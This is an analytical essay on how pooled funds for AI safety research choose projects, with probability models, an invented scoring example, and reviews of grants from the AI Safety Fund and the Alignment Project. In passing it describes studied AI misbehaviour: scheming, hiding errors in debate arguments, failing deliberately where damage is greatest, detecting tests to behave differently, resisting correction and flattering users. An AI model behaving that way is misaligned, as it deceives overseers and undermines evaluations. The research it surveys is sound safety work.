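OpenAI's announcement states the argument from diversity most clearly. The company's own safety work concentrates on methods that improve as models become more capable, and on gradual release, which lets it find problems while they are small. It thinks independent teams should test other assumptions and develop ideas that may not fit "any one organization's roadmap". Some of this research should still be useful if today's dominant methods stop working on more capable systems. OpenAI calls such work "uncorrelated",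 meaning it shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the company's own approach.

Critics would expect a company to avoid research that starts from the idea that its safety plan could fail, yet OpenAI gave that possibility as a reason for its funding. It also says that its money doesn't influence which projects the pool selects. Still, a company risks little by admitting that current methods might not be enough, since many researchers already believe this. An audit that found OpenAI breaking its safety promises would hurt the company much more. The argument supports the defenders on contested agendas, but it does little to rebut the claim that pools avoid research critical of their members.

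The danger of relying on one funder's taste became clear in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. It announced that it was leaving several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it wouldn't enter new ones in the near term. It said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work, so they couldn't win the money back by doing better research.

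Good Ventures' statement didn't name the areas, but a commenter on *Linkpost*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the decision, listed those they knew of: digital minds, gene editing, and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Researchers on digital minds study whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding*, another thread on the forum, wrote that Good Ventures had paid for much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They thought Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for digital sentience research because of the change, but called this estimate speculative.

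The commenter's list includes no technical alignment research, so the episode doesn't show that single funders neglect alignment. Good Ventures also partly relented later, becoming willing to consider work on digital minds again and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. This suggests that its preferences had limited AI policy grants too.

Another independent funder, The Navigation Fund, reduced the loss by promising to support Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026. Researchers benefit from having several funders with different tastes, but those funders don't have to form a pool. If Good Ventures and The Navigation Fund had put all their money into one fund with one selection process, the work on insects might have had no second chance. A pool keeps that second chance only if its selection rule lets a member support a project that the others don't want.

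A single funder can also support a wider range of research by letting others choose the projects. Resolution's research directors have substantial autonomy, and its staff now include a team working on agent foundations, a theoretical attempt to understand how minds form concepts, make decisions and reason about one another. The approach, pioneered by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most contested in AI safety. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying or stopping the race to build it generally more important than technical safety research. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution as a whole therefore supports a disputed programme.

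Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, as saying that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but neither majority support nor a clear market. AI safety looked like that to most people when his organisation first took it up. Berger has an interest in this view, but it points to a real weakness in pools. Governments answer to voters and companies to customers, so a pool made up mainly of those two would give considerable weight to majority support and market demand, which Berger says philanthropy can do without.

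### Share prices and single funders

Coefficient Giving's independence from AI companies has limits. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

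Most of Coefficient Giving's current money comes from one couple. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports total giving of more than $1 billion in 2025, across all causes. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of that came from other donors. She now calls the organisation "explicitly multidonor", so it is a little like a pool itself. Its staff still recommend the grants, but the events of 2024 show that its main donor can rule out whole subjects.

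Future growth depends much more on AI wealth. In September 2026, Smith reported an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger said that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would add about $40 billion to annual giving in the United States. Smith expected Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money.

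Anthropic went public that November, and the value of the gifts immediately began to move with the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) starts from an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, the same calculation gave $144 billion. The estimate leaves out a separate promise by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, Anthropic calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders haven't decided who will receive their money, so nobody can yet say how much will reach Coefficient Giving.

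A fall in AI share prices would therefore threaten its expansion more than the grants it has already promised. Resolution faces the same risk. If its first projects succeed, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million, and it mentions the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing as possible sources of money for the field. Its founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "We might need to yell", but some of the donors they need may own shares that would lose value if people heeded them.

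A pool that includes OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the same industry more directly, but its government members' budgets don't follow the stock market, so they could keep paying after a crash. Public money isn't always dependable either, as the doubt over the Alignment Project's second round suggests.

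## How the rule for choosing projects changes the outcome

Two pools with the same members, money and applications can fund very different research if they use different rules for turning members' opinions into grants. Critics of pooled funds assume that one reluctant member can keep a project out, and defenders assume that one keen member can bring a project in, and each assumption is true of some pools.

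### One objection or one enthusiast

Suppose a pool has *n* members, and each would accept a particular project with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under a unanimity rule, the pool funds the project with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.9, a pool of eight members funds the project 43% of the time. With 16 members, the number of backers that the AI Security Institute lists for the Alignment Project, the chance falls to 19%.

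A unanimity rule blocks some projects much more often than others. If each member would accept a benchmark with probability 0.99, a 16-member pool would fund it 85% of the time. If each would accept a theory project with probability 0.7, the pool would fund it about once in 300 tries, while a single funder with the same tastes would fund it 70% of the time. Underdal's law concerns the least enthusiastic party, but a pool can end up funding almost no contested research even when every member usually likes it.

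Under an individual-choice rule where every member can afford its favourites, a project needs only one enthusiast. If each member is an enthusiast with probability *q*, the chance of at least one enthusiast is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. When *q* is 0.1, this chance is 57% with eight members and 81% with 16. An extra member therefore improves a project's chances under individual choice, whereas it reduces them under unanimity. The defenders' claim that a varied membership widens research is therefore true under individual choice but not under unanimity.

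A weak project can also attract a keen member. If each of 16 members has only an independent 3% chance of being keen on a bad idea, there is still a 39% chance that at least one will be. Letting members choose individually therefore relies on each one to be careful with its own money.

Both formulas assume that members form their opinions independently, which real members rarely do. AI companies have similar worries about their reputations, and foundations often take advice from the same researchers. If all 16 members had identical tastes, the pool would behave like a single funder, with a 90% chance of accepting the first project and a 10% chance of containing an enthusiast. If the 16 instead formed four blocs (companies, governments, foundations and investors) and everyone in a bloc agreed, the pool would behave as if it had four members, and the chances would be 66% under unanimity and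 34% if one enthusiast were enough. Correlated tastes therefore weaken both the critics' argument and the defenders'.

### Six projects under four rules

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules affect particular kinds of research. An AI developer, a government agency and a foundation each put £1 million into a pool. Each member scores six proposed £1 million projects from 0 to 10. One project, the non-agentic design, is for an AI system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

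| Project | Developer | Government | Foundation | Total | Rules that fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 | Unanimity, scoring, individual choice with strikes |
| Automated red-teaming | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 | All four |
| Alignment theory | 7 | 3 | 8 | 18 | Scoring, individual choice with strikes |
| Infrastructure defence | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 | Individual choice |
| Non-agentic AI design | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | None |
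| Audit of members' safety promises | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | Individual choice |

Under unanimity, the members fund only projects that all of them score at 5 or more. The benchmark and the red-teaming both qualify, and £1 million stays unspent. Under a scoring rule, the members add up the scores and fund the top three projects, so alignment theory gets the last £1 million despite the government's low score.

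Individual choice gives a very different list. Each member pays for its own favourite, so the developer chooses red-teaming, the government chooses infrastructure defence and the foundation chooses the audit. If each member can first veto any project it scored below 3, the developer removes the audit and the non-agentic design, and the foundation removes infrastructure defence. The developer still chooses red-teaming, but the government then chooses the benchmark and the foundation chooses alignment theory.

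Alignment theory gets money under two of the rules and the audit under only one, although the foundation prefers the audit. The government is only unenthusiastic about theory, whereas the developer firmly opposes the audit. A pool can therefore fund contested science while rejecting criticism of its members. This result depends on the scores. The example assumes that the developer likes theory, which fits OpenAI's stated wish for research unlike its own. If the government had given theory a 2 instead of a 3, it would have struck out theory too.

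Under the scoring rule, the developer's zero comes close to a veto. If the developer had given the audit a 5, the audit would have tied with the benchmark for first place. A single zero matters less in a larger pool. If 15 members give the audit an 8 and one gives it a 0, it averages 7.5, which beats the benchmark's average of 7. However, four of the Alignment Project's 16 backers are AI or cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI). Four zeros among 16 scores would lower the audit's average to 6.

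Members can also score tactically. The government would rather fund infrastructure defence than theory. If it lowers its mark for theory from 3 to 1, theory's total drops to 16 and infrastructure defence takes its place. This has the same effect as a strike, but on the score sheet it would look like ordinary scepticism.

Under individual choice, the biology benchmark gets no money despite having the highest total, because it is nobody's favourite. Members might also hold back from funding a project they all like, hoping that someone else will pay. The three grants made under this rule are the same ones the members would have made separately. Pooling therefore hasn't made anyone more cautious, but the members have gained only a shared application form and perhaps some shared reviewing.

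### How the Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project combines parts of several rules. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a two-stage process. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the expected results and 200 for the budget. Research sponsors judged these submissions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Shortlisted applicants then wrote full proposals with a sponsor's help. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

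The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The first stage thus eliminated about seven in every eight applications, and the second about two in five of the rest. The guidance mentions the funders' own scoring only at the second stage. If a preference for safe topics shaped the result, it could have had the most effect among the sponsors, before any company scored an application.

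The planned timetable left a week between the application deadline and the shortlist, which is a short time to assess 800 proposals. Applicants rejected at this stage got no individual feedback. Someone who had proposed a study that could embarrass a company couldn't find out whether the subject had counted against the proposal, and might reasonably suspect that it had.

An application also had to pass all five criteria. This works like a unanimity rule, with criteria in place of members. If a project has a 90% chance of passing each criterion, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. An idea with no obvious use could fail on actionability however highly it scored on innovation. But elsewhere in the same document, the institute told applicants that reviewers would judge expressions of interest "holistically", so it is hard to know how strictly they applied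 the rule.

The actionability criterion is the most likely to worry critics. Under it, reviewers consider how the research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs" in developing or deploying AI safely. A proposal that assumes today's methods will fail may meet no need that companies currently recognise. But the word "or" helps critical research, since a regulator might well need a study that the industry would rather not see. The institute also told applicants that it had no preference for empirical over theoretical work, or for immediate over long-term results. These assurances protect alignment theory better than they protect the audit in the invented example, which might fall outside the project's scope because the call is for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems.

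### Separate money within the pool

Other parts of the rules resemble individual choice. Under the guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Some funders accept applications from companies, for example, and others don't. The institute recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly, but six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general. A theorist who needed two years would therefore have needed another member to fund the project.

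The clearest case is Canada's contribution, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) reserved for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects that each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Three of the four lead researchers already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. This may only be because the chairs include many of the country's best AI researchers, but members who choose projects for themselves can easily end up funding people they know.

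The Canadian projects aren't especially cautious. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct an AI system that resists correction, or whether such systems need more fundamental safeguards. The second answer would be awkward for any company that relies on this kind of training. His colleague Bei Jiang is estimating the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them, such as unusual ways to get past a model's safeguards. Brooks notes that models can't be compared on these failures without such estimates, and a fair comparison will usually make some company look worse than its rivals. Zhijing Jin is seeking provable guarantees for groups of AI agents, and Yonatan Kahn is using simulated physics data to study how models learn.

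An earmark like Canada's protects a member's preferred projects from the other members, at least if that member also makes the final choice. Brooks doesn't explain how much CIFAR relied on the institute's reviewers. The protection was also limited here, since $165,000 is a small grant in a pool that offers up to £1 million.

The rules also include something like a strike right, because the institute and its partners could remove an applicant who did not meet their due diligence requirements. The institute's stated grounds are financial instability, fraud risk and failure to meet the eligibility criteria, none of which concerns the subject of the research. It says applicants may also face further checks, but does not describe them. A member that wanted to stop a project could try to use those checks, but there is no evidence that any member has.

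### OpenAI's late money

OpenAI says that its contribution doesn't "influence the existing process". The dates support this, since OpenAI joined months after the full proposals were due. Applicants didn't know OpenAI would become a funder, so they couldn't have avoided topics for fear of annoying it as one. They did know about Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which had been members since the launch.

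Money that arrives after the members have ranked the projects can pay for research its donor would have opposed. If the invented pool received another £1 million at that stage, the scoring rule would assign it to infrastructure defence. A further £2 million would pay for the non-agentic design and the audit. If the developer had supplied all £3 million, some of its money would have gone to the two projects it liked least.

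Whether OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution worked like this depends on how the Alignment Project matched the money to vetted proposals. If the institute funded proposals in ranked order, OpenAI had no say, but if OpenAI picked from the vetted proposals, it could have avoided projects it disliked without changing how anyone reviewed them. OpenAI adds only that Renaissance Philanthropy, another member, helps administer the grant. OpenAI's assurance also covers only the first round, so a company that is already a member when the next call goes out could score proposals by its own criteria like anyone else.

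| Question | What is public | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Did members use their own criteria? | The rules allowed it | Which members did so, and what the criteria were |
| Did partners remove applicants? | The rules allowed it after due diligence | How many they removed, and why |
| Who paid for each project? | Canada's four projects, and OpenAI's total contribution | How OpenAI's money and most of the rest matched up with projects |
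| Why did proposals fail? | The five criteria and the numbers at each stage | The scores, and the topics of the rejected proposals |

The third of these gaps makes it hard to learn from the grant to LawZero, which critics might not have expected. LawZero's project, as the institute describes it, includes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. To reduce the risk of deception, its researchers train the checker to minimise agency, meaning any tendency to pursue its own goals. The project resembles the non-agentic design that gets no money under any rule in the invented example, and it is in tension with the AI companies' efforts to build more capable agents. Either no company objected to the grant or none could block it. If a company helped to pay for it, that would be good evidence that companies tolerate rival agendas. If a government or a foundation paid for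 all of it, the grant would show only that the company members hadn't stopped others from spending their own money.

### Reviewers and unfamiliar ideas

Every rule depends on reviewers' scores, and reviewers may mark down unusual ideas even when they have nothing to lose. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 reviewers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers scored the likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

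To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. They had enough background information on 689 reviewer-proposal pairs to control for other differences, such as the applicant's publication record. Among these, moving from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a drop of 2.67 points in the score (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation.

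The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, those with slightly more novelty tended to score higher. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, so they say they can't rule out that the most novel proposals were of lower quality on average. A new combination of keywords is also only a rough sign of a new idea.

Their result on expertise is firmer, because they did assign reviewers at random. Reviewers from fields close to a proposal's scored it about one point lower than reviewers from the most distant fields. The researchers think that experts notice more flaws. Using only the scores of the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking of 150. In an alignment fund, a theory project might get its lowest scores from other theorists while more lenient generalists reviewed a benchmark.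 A fund could reduce the problem by comparing theory proposals only with one another.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' private interests didn't explain the patterns. This weakens the case against pools, because a foundation that relies on outside experts could penalise novelty just as much as a coalition that includes companies. The Alignment Project asks for ideas that go beyond incremental improvements, which might offset some of the penalty, but it also asks for feasibility and a good track record.

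Pools may be more exposed to a problem that arises when reviewers see one another's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave a score, saw made-up scores that they believed came from other experts, and could then change their own. The researchers varied whether the made-up scores were higher or lower.

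Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores tended to go back and look for weaknesses, while others more often said they were confident in their first judgement or already agreed with everyone else.

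The difference is less clear in a stricter comparison. Reviewers who began with very high or very low scores could often see disagreement in only one direction, so Lane and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from the middle of the range. In the simplest version, the changes were nearly equal, at 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. When they compared each reviewer's reactions across several proposals, the changes were 0.91 down and 0.51 up.

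A rough calculation suggests how this could affect a contested project. Suppose one reviewer gives it an 8 and another gives it a 2, while both give a benchmark project a 5, so each project averages 5. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and react as they did in the main analysis, the 8 becomes 7.24 and the 2 becomes 2.45. The contested project's average falls to about 4.85, while the benchmark project's stays at 5. This small loss could decide which of two closely matched projects gets the last grant.

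The experiment tested shared scores, not novelty, and medical researchers may react differently from AI researchers. Still, the Alignment Project used a moderation board alongside its expert reviewers, and such boards usually exist to reconcile different opinions. To protect divisive projects, a pool could keep each reviewer's original score and set aside some money for proposals that at least one expert rated very highly.

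### Paying for enthusiasm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further and built its whole procedure, called the S-process, around enthusiasm. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a few other donors. The donors appoint several recommenders, who read the applications separately. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant already has. A recommender might think that an auditor's first $300,000 would do a lot of good and that anything beyond $1 million would do very little.

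The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money they would trust each one to direct. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend their share, accounting for what the others have given. The recommenders meet to discuss the results and can change their curves before the donors make the final decisions.

The procedure is designed to favour a project that one recommender loves over one that all of them mildly like. In the invented example, a recommender who shared the foundation's tastes could send money to the audit even if everyone else gave it a zero. The curves also reduce the waiting problem, because a recommender can see what an applicant would get from the others and fund the shortfall.

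Donors make the final decision, and a donor who dislikes a recommender's choices can trust that person with less money. Reducing that trust is still quite different from vetoing a single project, because the donor has to mark down the recommender's judgement as a whole.

The donors in the S-process are private individuals who care about similar things, so its record is weak evidence of how an AI company would behave under the same rules. A company could join without paying for the audit, since its money would follow the choices of recommenders it trusted, but its name would still be on the fund that paid for it. The company might ask for the right to strike projects as a condition of joining, and the audit would then be excluded again.

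## What the existing pools have funded

The critics predict lists of grants that are heavy on evaluations and light on disputed alignment research. To compare the pools fairly, it helps to sort all their grants by what each project mainly produces:

- *Evaluation or red-teaming*: a measurement of what AI models do, or a better way of measuring it.
- *Other technical work*: a tool, training method, system design or experiment meant to make AI safer.
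- *Alignment theory*: a mathematical account of when AI systems will behave as intended and when they won't.
- *Governance*: work on the laws, institutions and agreements through which people control AI.

Any of these projects could also be member-critical, so whether they are is a separate question. Funds publish little more than titles and short summaries, and some projects could reasonably be labeled differently.

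### The AI Safety Fund's two rounds

The AI Safety Fund awarded its first round of grants by invitation. Meridian, which then ran the fund, said in an April 2024 update published by the Frontier Model Forum that the money would go to "solicited grantees" working on new ways to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). All of these grants count as evaluation or red-teaming because the fund solicited only that kind of work.

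The same update limited the fund to research on models that companies had already deployed. This rule suits evaluations, which need an existing model. It excludes most alignment theory, which often concerns systems that nobody has built, and it would have excluded LawZero's attempt to design a new kind of AI. It also excludes research on models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, where serious problems may appear first. But the rule doesn't shield members from embarrassment, because many deployed models are products on sale.

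In late 2024, the fund opened applications for its second round, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound). It received more than 100 proposals. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 winners, who had received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each.

| Grantee | Project | Label |
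|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| FAR.AI | Quantifying the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools | Evaluation or red-teaming |
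| Nemesys Insights | ICS benchmark and human uplift study | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| Apollo Research | Black-box monitors for scheming | Other technical work |
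| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins | Other technical work |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of AI agents | Other technical work |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents | Other technical work |

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI's help. ICS usually stands for industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, so the Nemesys study presumably measures how much AI would help someone attack or defend those systems.

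Seven of the 11 projects are evaluations or red-teaming. FAR.AI's is the least certain classification of the seven, since its purpose might be to build better defences rather than to measure anything. Another reader might also count Apollo's monitors, because they are of little use until somebody tests them. The count could be anywhere from six to eight, which is still a majority.

The remaining four projects are more varied than the critics would expect. One is a black-box monitor, which judges an AI agent by what it writes and does rather than by its internal workings, so an outside group can build one without deep access to a company's model. The project makes sense only if scheming is a realistic danger, which some researchers doubt, so the pool was willing to fund at least one project with a contested premise. The Toronto researchers are studying whether AI agents curb one another's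 misbehaviour by penalising it. Caltech's detector protects people against misuse and may not involve a deployed frontier model. If it doesn't, the fund had relaxed its rule by the second round.

The list includes no alignment theory or governance research. It also seems to include nothing on synthetic content, one of the four topics the fund had requested, possibly because the proposals on it were weak. None of the titles includes a company's name, but several of the evaluations presumably test members' models, so the titles are a poor guide to whether members will be comfortable with the results.

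### Drift or founding scope

Most of this list follows from the fund's original focus on evaluations and red-teaming, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023. If the members settled for something too cautious, they did so when they chose that focus, before anyone applied.

The two rounds are evidence against drift. Evaluations made up all of the first round and about two thirds of the second. The fund had planned to broaden its work, announcing in its April 2024 update that later open calls would cover identifying serious risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting protections in place. The monitors and the detector belong to the third area, which the invited round had left out.

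The comparison isn't quite fair, because an open call brings in ideas that a fund's staff wouldn't have thought to invite. Still, if applicants had learned from the first round to propose only benchmarks, the second should have looked more like the first. Either that effect was weak or the wider call outweighed it. The 90 or so rejected proposals would help show which, but the Forum's announcement lists only the winners.

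Two small signs suggest movement the other way. In April 2024 the fund hoped to attract people who would "build frontier models aligned with human values". The Forum's December 2025 description of the fund's purpose mentions responsible development, lower risks and standardised evaluations, but not alignment with human values. Administrators often trim this kind of language, so the omission is weak evidence by itself. The other sign is the plan to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, which would matter only if those projects were also less contentious.

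The change of manager makes the second round harder to interpret. Meridian ran the fund when the call went out, but the Forum had taken over by the time it announced the 11 winners. Meridian may have chosen some or all of them. If so, the next grants will be the first that the companies' association has selected from start to finish, and any effect of the handover would show up there.

The members don't seem to have added much money since 2023, when they announced more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum still gives that figure. The second round used about half of it. A fund that spends down a single pledge has few opportunities to drift, and its staff have less reason to please members than if new contributions were due every year.

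### An agenda from one member's laboratory

The Alignment Project is run by the AI Security Institute's alignment team and began with a very different text, the team's existing research agenda. The team wrote in that agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, that it wanted to "conduct and fund theory research". Much of the agenda concerns debate between AI systems.

The team hopes to prove that debate makes honesty the best strategy, but a known obstacle is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest system can sometimes produce a long argument with a mistake that nobody can find in a reasonable time. In such debates, defending the truth can be far harder than defending a falsehood, even if the honest system is just as capable.

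If researchers solved that problem, learning theory could usually guarantee honest behaviour with probability 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a small error rate. If *ε* is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions will fail on about 1,000 of them. Ordinary learning theory treats those failures as random, so if most questions are routine, most failures will be harmless. But a very capable system might choose to fail on the questions where failure would do the most damage. The team wanted theorists to work on guarantees that would hold even for such a system.

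This agenda shaped the pool's call for proposals. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks for work on either of two problems: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. It divides these into questions for particular disciplines, arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute deliberately picked areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. It also let applicants propose work on other problems and pointed them to other organisations' agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

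A committee of cautious funders seems unlikely to have chosen obfuscated arguments as a compromise. One member already cared about this kind of theory, wrote a call around it, and persuaded other organisations to help pay. A pool can take this kind of risk because its members don't really set the agenda together. This supports the defenders' claim that pools can fund contested research, but the credit belongs to whoever wrote the call.

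### Ten of the 60 grants

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries and awarded 60 grants. Its announcement links to a full list of awardees, but several searches did not find it. Ten of the funded projects can be identified from what the institute and the grantees' institutions have published.

| Researchers | Project | Label |
|---|---|---|
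| LawZero | Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design | Other technical work |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | More predictable optimisers | Other technical work |
| Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Other technical work |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues, Yale and MIT | Mechanism and information design for AI | Alignment theory |
| Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of misalignment | Alignment theory |
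| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari, Stanford | The data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Alignment theory |
| Jin, Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Alignment theory |
| Kong, Alberta | Statistical foundations of corrective training | Alignment theory |
| Jiang, Alberta | Rates of very rare failures | Evaluation or red-teaming |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, Tübingen | Models' ability to tell when they face a test | Evaluation or red-teaming |

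Five of the ten projects are alignment theory, three are other technical work, and two are evaluations. These labels are debatable. Kahn calls his simulated data a benchmark, but he would use it to test theories of learning rather than to grade models. Jiang's project is partly statistical theory. The economists at Yale and MIT want to design "rules of the game" around AI systems, which could loosely be called governance.

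With Scientist AI, the best known of these projects, LawZero is trying to prevent deception through the system's design. Ordinary language models learn from human writing, in which people argue, flatter and lie. LawZero wants its system to track the source and trustworthiness of each piece of web text. The system could then learn that somebody holds an opinion without adopting it, or learn how people manipulate one another without starting to do it. The part that proposes hypotheses and the part that checks them would communicate in ordinary language, so people could follow the reasoning. This depends on the written exchange reflecting how the system reaches its conclusions, which isn't guaranteed.

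The grant is weak evidence that the pool welcomes outsiders, even though Scientist AI competes with the way the pool's company members build AI. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, according to the AI Security Institute. There is no public evidence that he took part in the decision, but his reputation alone might have been enough to win the grant. A less famous researcher whose idea also competed with the companies' approach could have found it harder to convince the reviewers.

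The economists' project starts from the fact that an AI system can adapt to its user's preferences over time. This makes the system more useful but may also create new problems. For example, a system that learns its user likes agreement might stop offering corrections. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to model such trade-offs between capability and safety, and to work out what a system should remember. It isn't obvious how much of a theory made for people applies to software whose aims depend on its training.

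Benjamin Van Roy's project will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Informed researchers disagree about whether ordinary training is likely to do this. The project is close to the opposite of uncontroversial research, and the pool that funded it includes companies that train AI systems.

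Even the evaluation grants could cause members trouble. The Tübingen group will study *test awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well in tests and differently in use, so its test results would be weak evidence of its safety. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that the grant will pay five researchers to work on this full time for two years. They plan to publish benchmarks, as well as techniques for probing models' internal workings and for reducing test awareness. If they find that test awareness is common, everyone who relies on evaluations will have a problem, including the companies that cite them as proof of safety.

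### How much ten grants can tell

These ten projects aren't a random sample. The institute chose three of them to illustrate the range of its portfolio, Canada earmarked money for four, and universities or research institutes publicised the other three. Institutions may be quicker to publicise an unusual theory project than another benchmark. Two of the ten are evaluations, so depending on the other 50 grants, the total could be anywhere from two to 52 out of 60.

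The higher figure is very unlikely because the pool's call asked for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, and a benchmark that only measured a danger would have been a poor fit. If the AI Safety Fund's many evaluations reflect its founding scope and not its funders' timidity, then the Alignment Project's many theory grants also reflect its founding scope and aren't evidence that its funders were courageous.

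The difference between the two lists could also be partly due to chance. They contain 21 identifiable projects, nine of which are evaluations. Assigning those nine labels at random would give the AI Safety Fund seven or more of them about 6% of the time. The difference is convincing because each fund announced in advance what kind of work it wanted.

### The same companies in both funds

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The AI Safety Fund mostly funds evaluations, while the Alignment Project appears to mostly fund other work, which suggests that company money does not inevitably push a pool towards evaluations.

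The companies created the AI Safety Fund together with philanthropists, whereas the Alignment Project belongs to a government institute. Anthropic joined the Alignment Project when the agenda was already close to the institute's own, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined only after the reviewers had finished. Companies may therefore accept an agenda they would not have written themselves.

This suggests a more precise version of the critics' claim, that pools lean towards evaluations when AI companies set the topics, and much less when companies only contribute. Two funds can't establish this, especially since they started almost two years apart and research fashions changed in between. In 2023 governments were setting up their first institutes to test AI models, and evaluations were an obvious gap to fill. By 2025 many more people could run a benchmark, and the institute's staff were looking for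 what others had missed.

### The round that did not open

The Alignment Project can't yet show whether an adventurous agenda lasts. The UK government had promised a second round for summer 2026, and in March the project was still telling researchers on its website to expect one. By August, the AI Security Institute was saying that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It gave no reason on the project's page, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

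Lack of money is one possible explanation. In February ministers said £27 million was available, and the institute later said the first round had awarded that amount. A second round would therefore have needed new pledges from members. A shortage of applicants shouldn't have been an obstacle, since more than 700 had received nothing in the first round and some of them would surely have applied again.

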